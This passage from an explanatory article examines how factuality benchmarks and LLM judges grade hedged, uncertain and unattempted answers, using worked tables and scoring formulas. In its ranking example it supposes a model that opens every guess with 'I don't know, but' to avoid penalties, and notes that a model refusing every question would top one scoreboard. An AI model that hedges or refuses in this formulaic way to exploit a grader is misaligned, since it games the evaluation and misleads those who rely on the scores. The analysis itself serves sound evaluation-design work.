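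The effect of hedging also depends on the task. Datta and Baitalik gave their judge a reference answer for every pair, while EMBER's judges had to determine on their own which response was right. A judge that can't reliably identify the right answer may rely more on tone. When both answers are acceptable, even a slight preference for unhedged wording can decide the result. In a further test, Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's responses over GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, this fell to 22.8%.

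Grading each answer separately against a reference therefore seems safer than comparing pairs. An evaluator can check for remaining bias by grading a sample of answers with and without their hedges and counting how many grades change. Removing the hedges before grading would avoid the problem, as long as the evaluator keeps the original wording for the confidence score.

### Grading rules in factuality benchmarks

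A judge's instructions may also cause it to treat hedged answers differently. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has the best-known grading rules. Each answer is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged answer is graded correct if it is right and incorrect if it is wrong. "Not attempted" is for answers that neither contain the full reference answer nor contradict it. *SealQA* (2025) and *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reuse this grading prompt.

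*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) graded the same answers ten times with the original prompt and looked for those whose grades varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring causes of this variation. Under the revised prompt, an answer that gives several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, whereas under the original it counted as incorrect.

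The grading prompt in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes an example answer which says that the model is "not aware" of who proposed a thought experiment, but names two philosophers who could have. One of the two is right, yet the answer counts as not attempted because it says that the model does not know.

The table applies the three sets of rules to invented answers about Manet.

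| Answer | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was probably Paris." | correct | correct | correct |
| "It was probably Lyon." | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| "It was either Paris or Rouen." | incorrect | not attempted | no specific rule |
| "I don't know, but it could have been Paris." | correct | correct | not attempted |

Other graders define an attempt differently. Yeh and colleagues tell their grader to ignore linguistic cues and count even a random guess as an attempt. *Cortex* (2026) describes its "not attempted" grade as including uncertainty, but its prompt mentions only answers that admit not knowing, refuse or are too vague to make a factual claim. A hedged answer such as "It was probably Paris" would therefore be "not attempted" under the description but not under the prompt.

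The names of published measures can also be misleading. Haas and colleagues label their column of unattempted answers "Hedged", and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) calls the share of unattempted answers the "hedging rate", so a model that wrote "probably" in every answer could have a hedging rate of zero. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports grades of correct, incorrect and uncertain. Without the grading instructions, a reader can't tell whether a right answer containing "probably" would count as correct or uncertain.

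Small differences in these rules can have large effects. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) scored the open model OLMo 3 in two ways, one of which counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained an abstention phrase. The scores differed by 0.309, and 0.273 of that came from how each method identified abstentions. Such rules can give different results for a reply that opens with doubt and then gives an answer.

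### How the rule changes the ranking

Suppose three models start with the same answers to a 100-question test. Of these, 40 are high-confidence answers, 30 of them correct, and 60 are guesses, 15 of them correct. All three models state the high-confidence answers plainly but handle the guesses differently. Each model's net score is its number of correct answers minus its number of incorrect ones.

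| Model | What it does with its 60 guesses | Net score, SimpleQA's grades | Net score, AA-Omniscience's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | states them plainly | 45 − 55 = −10 | 45 − 55 = −10 |
| B | begins each with "I don't know, but it could have been" | 45 − 55 = −10 | 30 − 10 = +20 |
| C | refuses 40 and states 20 plainly, 5 of them right | 35 − 25 = +10 | 35 − 25 = +10 |

Under SimpleQA's grades, Model B looks no more honest than Model A, which never expresses doubt, and Model C ranks first. Under AA-Omniscience's grades, Model B ranks first because its 45 wrong guesses are not penalized, although it also gets no credit for its 15 right ones. The most useful fact about Model B is that it warned the reader about every guess, and neither rule records this.

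The formula that combines the grades matters as well. SimpleQA's main score is an F-score:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Wei and colleagues point out that a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, but the formula also rewards much weaker guesses. Compared with leaving a question unanswered, a guess with probability p of being right adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.40 therefore gains from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right.

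If a wrong answer loses k points and an unattempted one loses none, guessing is worthwhile only when the probability p of being right is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 50% for AA-Omniscience, which uses a penalty of 1, and 80% for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which uses a penalty of 4.

The table applies these formulas to results that Haas and colleagues published for four models from 2024 and 2025. The first three columns are percentages of all questions.

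| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | +11.7 | −119.1 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | +7.2 | −123.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 34.9 | −28.2 | −216.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | +2.9 | −46.0 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks last by F-score, third with a penalty of 1, and first with a penalty of 4. A model that refused every question would score 0 with either penalty, beating all four models in the last column.

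Many benchmarks score an admission of doubt the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reviewed influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty.

Current models also rank differently on different measures. In the results for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54 against Fable's 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, measured as the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct.

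These figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly and Carbon only about 5%, though Carbon answered only about 59% correctly. Users might prefer Fable if they can check the answers and Carbon if they can't. But none of the three measures distinguishes "It was probably Lyon" from "It was definitely Lyon", so they can't show how many of the wrong answers were hedged.
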